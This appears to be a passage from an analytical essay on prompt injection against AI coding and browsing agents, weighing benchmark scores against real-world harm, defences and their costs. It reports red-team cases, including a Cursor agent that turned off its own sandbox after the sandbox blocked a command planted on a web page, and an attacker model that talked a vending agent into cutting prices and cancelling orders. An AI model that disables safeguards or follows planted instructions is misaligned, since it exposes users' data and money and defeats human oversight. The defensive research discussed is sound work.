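In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported flaws in the browsers inside five coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). In Cursor, a web page contained a hidden command for the agent. The agent asked to run it, and the user could approve with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox, which is meant to contain such commands, blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

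The flaws in OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop were different. If the user clicked the assistant's link to a file in a downloaded project, that file could read the rest of the user's disk, including passwords and keys. This attack depends on a mistake in the browser's access rules. The disk would be exposed even if the agent resisted every planted instruction in a benchmark, so no injection score for the model would have revealed the problem.

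Researchers staged these attacks as demonstrations, and nobody was harmed. Forever's test on Cursor opened a calculator, and its search for passwords ran on its own machine. A demonstration is stronger evidence than a benchmark score that a product is vulnerable as sold, with its safeguards in place. But it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attempt that worked and seldom count the ones that failed.

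Such a flaw harms customers only if someone with a motive exploits it before the developer fixes it, and the harm is reported only if someone notices. An attack may well go unnoticed, because agents in RedTeamCUA often completed both the attack and the user's task in the same run. A lack of reported victims would therefore be only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in one of the company's offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, cancel another customer's order, and offer an item valued at over $100 for 50 cents. This is some evidence that an attacker developed for tests can also succeed against an agent with real customers. But it's a single case, chosen by the developer, and it doesn't show how closely success rates in tests match those against deployed agents.

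### What defences achieve and what they cost

Training a model to recognise attacks requires nothing from the user. It probably explains much of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, since both were run on the same tests without safeguards. OpenAI reports that an attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks. Judging how fully it does so would require success rates on harmless tasks, including tasks that involve following instructions on a page.

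Detectors vary widely in quality. According to Anthropic, the older safeguards for Opus 4.5 in the browser lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the newer ones lowered it to 1.4%. Auto mode had a larger effect. Red-teamers succeeded in about 406 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and in one with auto mode on. Anthropic attributes this to attacks having to defeat both the detectors and the classifier independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were independent, the two together would miss 1%. But an attacker who knows about both layers will look for an attack that gets past both. The result would be more convincing if the red-teamers had known about auto mode and tried to get around it.

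Detectors can raise false alarms, and the browser results don't include a rate for them. Even a low rate can matter. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless page in 200, a task that involves 40 harmless pages has an 18% chance of being interrupted. If it's also true that one page in 10,000 is hostile and the detector catches 95% of those, only about one alarm in 54 is real, and users will soon learn to ignore them.

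User confirmation has the same weakness. Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports, saying that the user had already agreed to trust the project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that refusing makes the assistant unusable, so everyone agrees and the request provides "zero protection". That is too sweeping as a claim about confirmation in general. A request to confirm a specific payment, with the amount and recipient, gives the user something to check, which a request to trust an entire folder doesn't. But every confirmation takes time, and Operator, which often stopped to ask, completed only about a quarter to a half of its tasks in the test by Chen, Ma and colleagues. Warnings in the prompt take less time, but their effect has been unreliable.

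Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage even if the model follows the injected instructions. An agent that can't open the user's email can't leak it, and a payment card with a $200 limit caps the loss at $200. TechRepublic recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and having ordinary software check each action against what the user has authorised. The survey by Deng and colleagues also covers systems that monitor an agent's actions and can block or undo them. Undoing an action can restore a deleted file, but it can't retrieve a password that has already left the computer.

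These limits make an agent less useful. Anthropic warns that injection is most dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, but many errands need both. An agent without access to email can't fetch the login code that the ticket seller sends. A developer could instead grant access to a single message, which preserves most of the protection but takes more work to build. The injection scores from Anthropic and OpenAI don't measure this kind of protection well, because a theft of $20 and a theft of $20,000 each count as one successful attack.

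### What would connect the scores to the field?

To find out whether test scores predict harm, researchers would have to compare several products by the share of hostile encounters in which the attack succeeds, both in tests and in use. Counting victims isn't enough, because a product that has more users and attracts more attackers may have more victims even if it resists each attack better. Cautious companies may also choose the products with the best scores and then restrict them more tightly, which would make the scores look more predictive than they are.

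Collecting enough data is easier than it seems, at least for a developer. About 16 successful attacks are enough to estimate the success rate to within roughly 50% either way. If one in 1,000 encounters led to a successful attack and one page in 10,000 were hostile, that would take 16,000 encounters, or 160 million pages. A million users reading 20 pages a day would read that many in eight days. Recognising the successful attacks is harder, because a developer's logs show the attacks its detectors caught, while the estimate depends most on the ones they missed.

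Researchers could get around this by planting the attacks themselves. They would put harmless instructions on pages they own, such as one to open a second page the user never asked for, and invite consenting users to send their agents there. They would then know how many agents encountered each instruction and how many followed it, and could run the same instructions in a laboratory for comparison. Models and detectors are less likely to flag an instruction to open a harmless page than one to send away a password, so the rates would probably overstate how often serious attacks succeed, though the ranking of products might still be informative.

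The closest current test is Gray Swan's three-week contest, which offers large prizes for injection attacks on agent products as their developers ship them. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Comparing the results with the same products' benchmark scores would at least test whether the scores still hold once real safeguards are added. It wouldn't show how often ordinary users encounter attacks, because every encounter in a contest is hostile.
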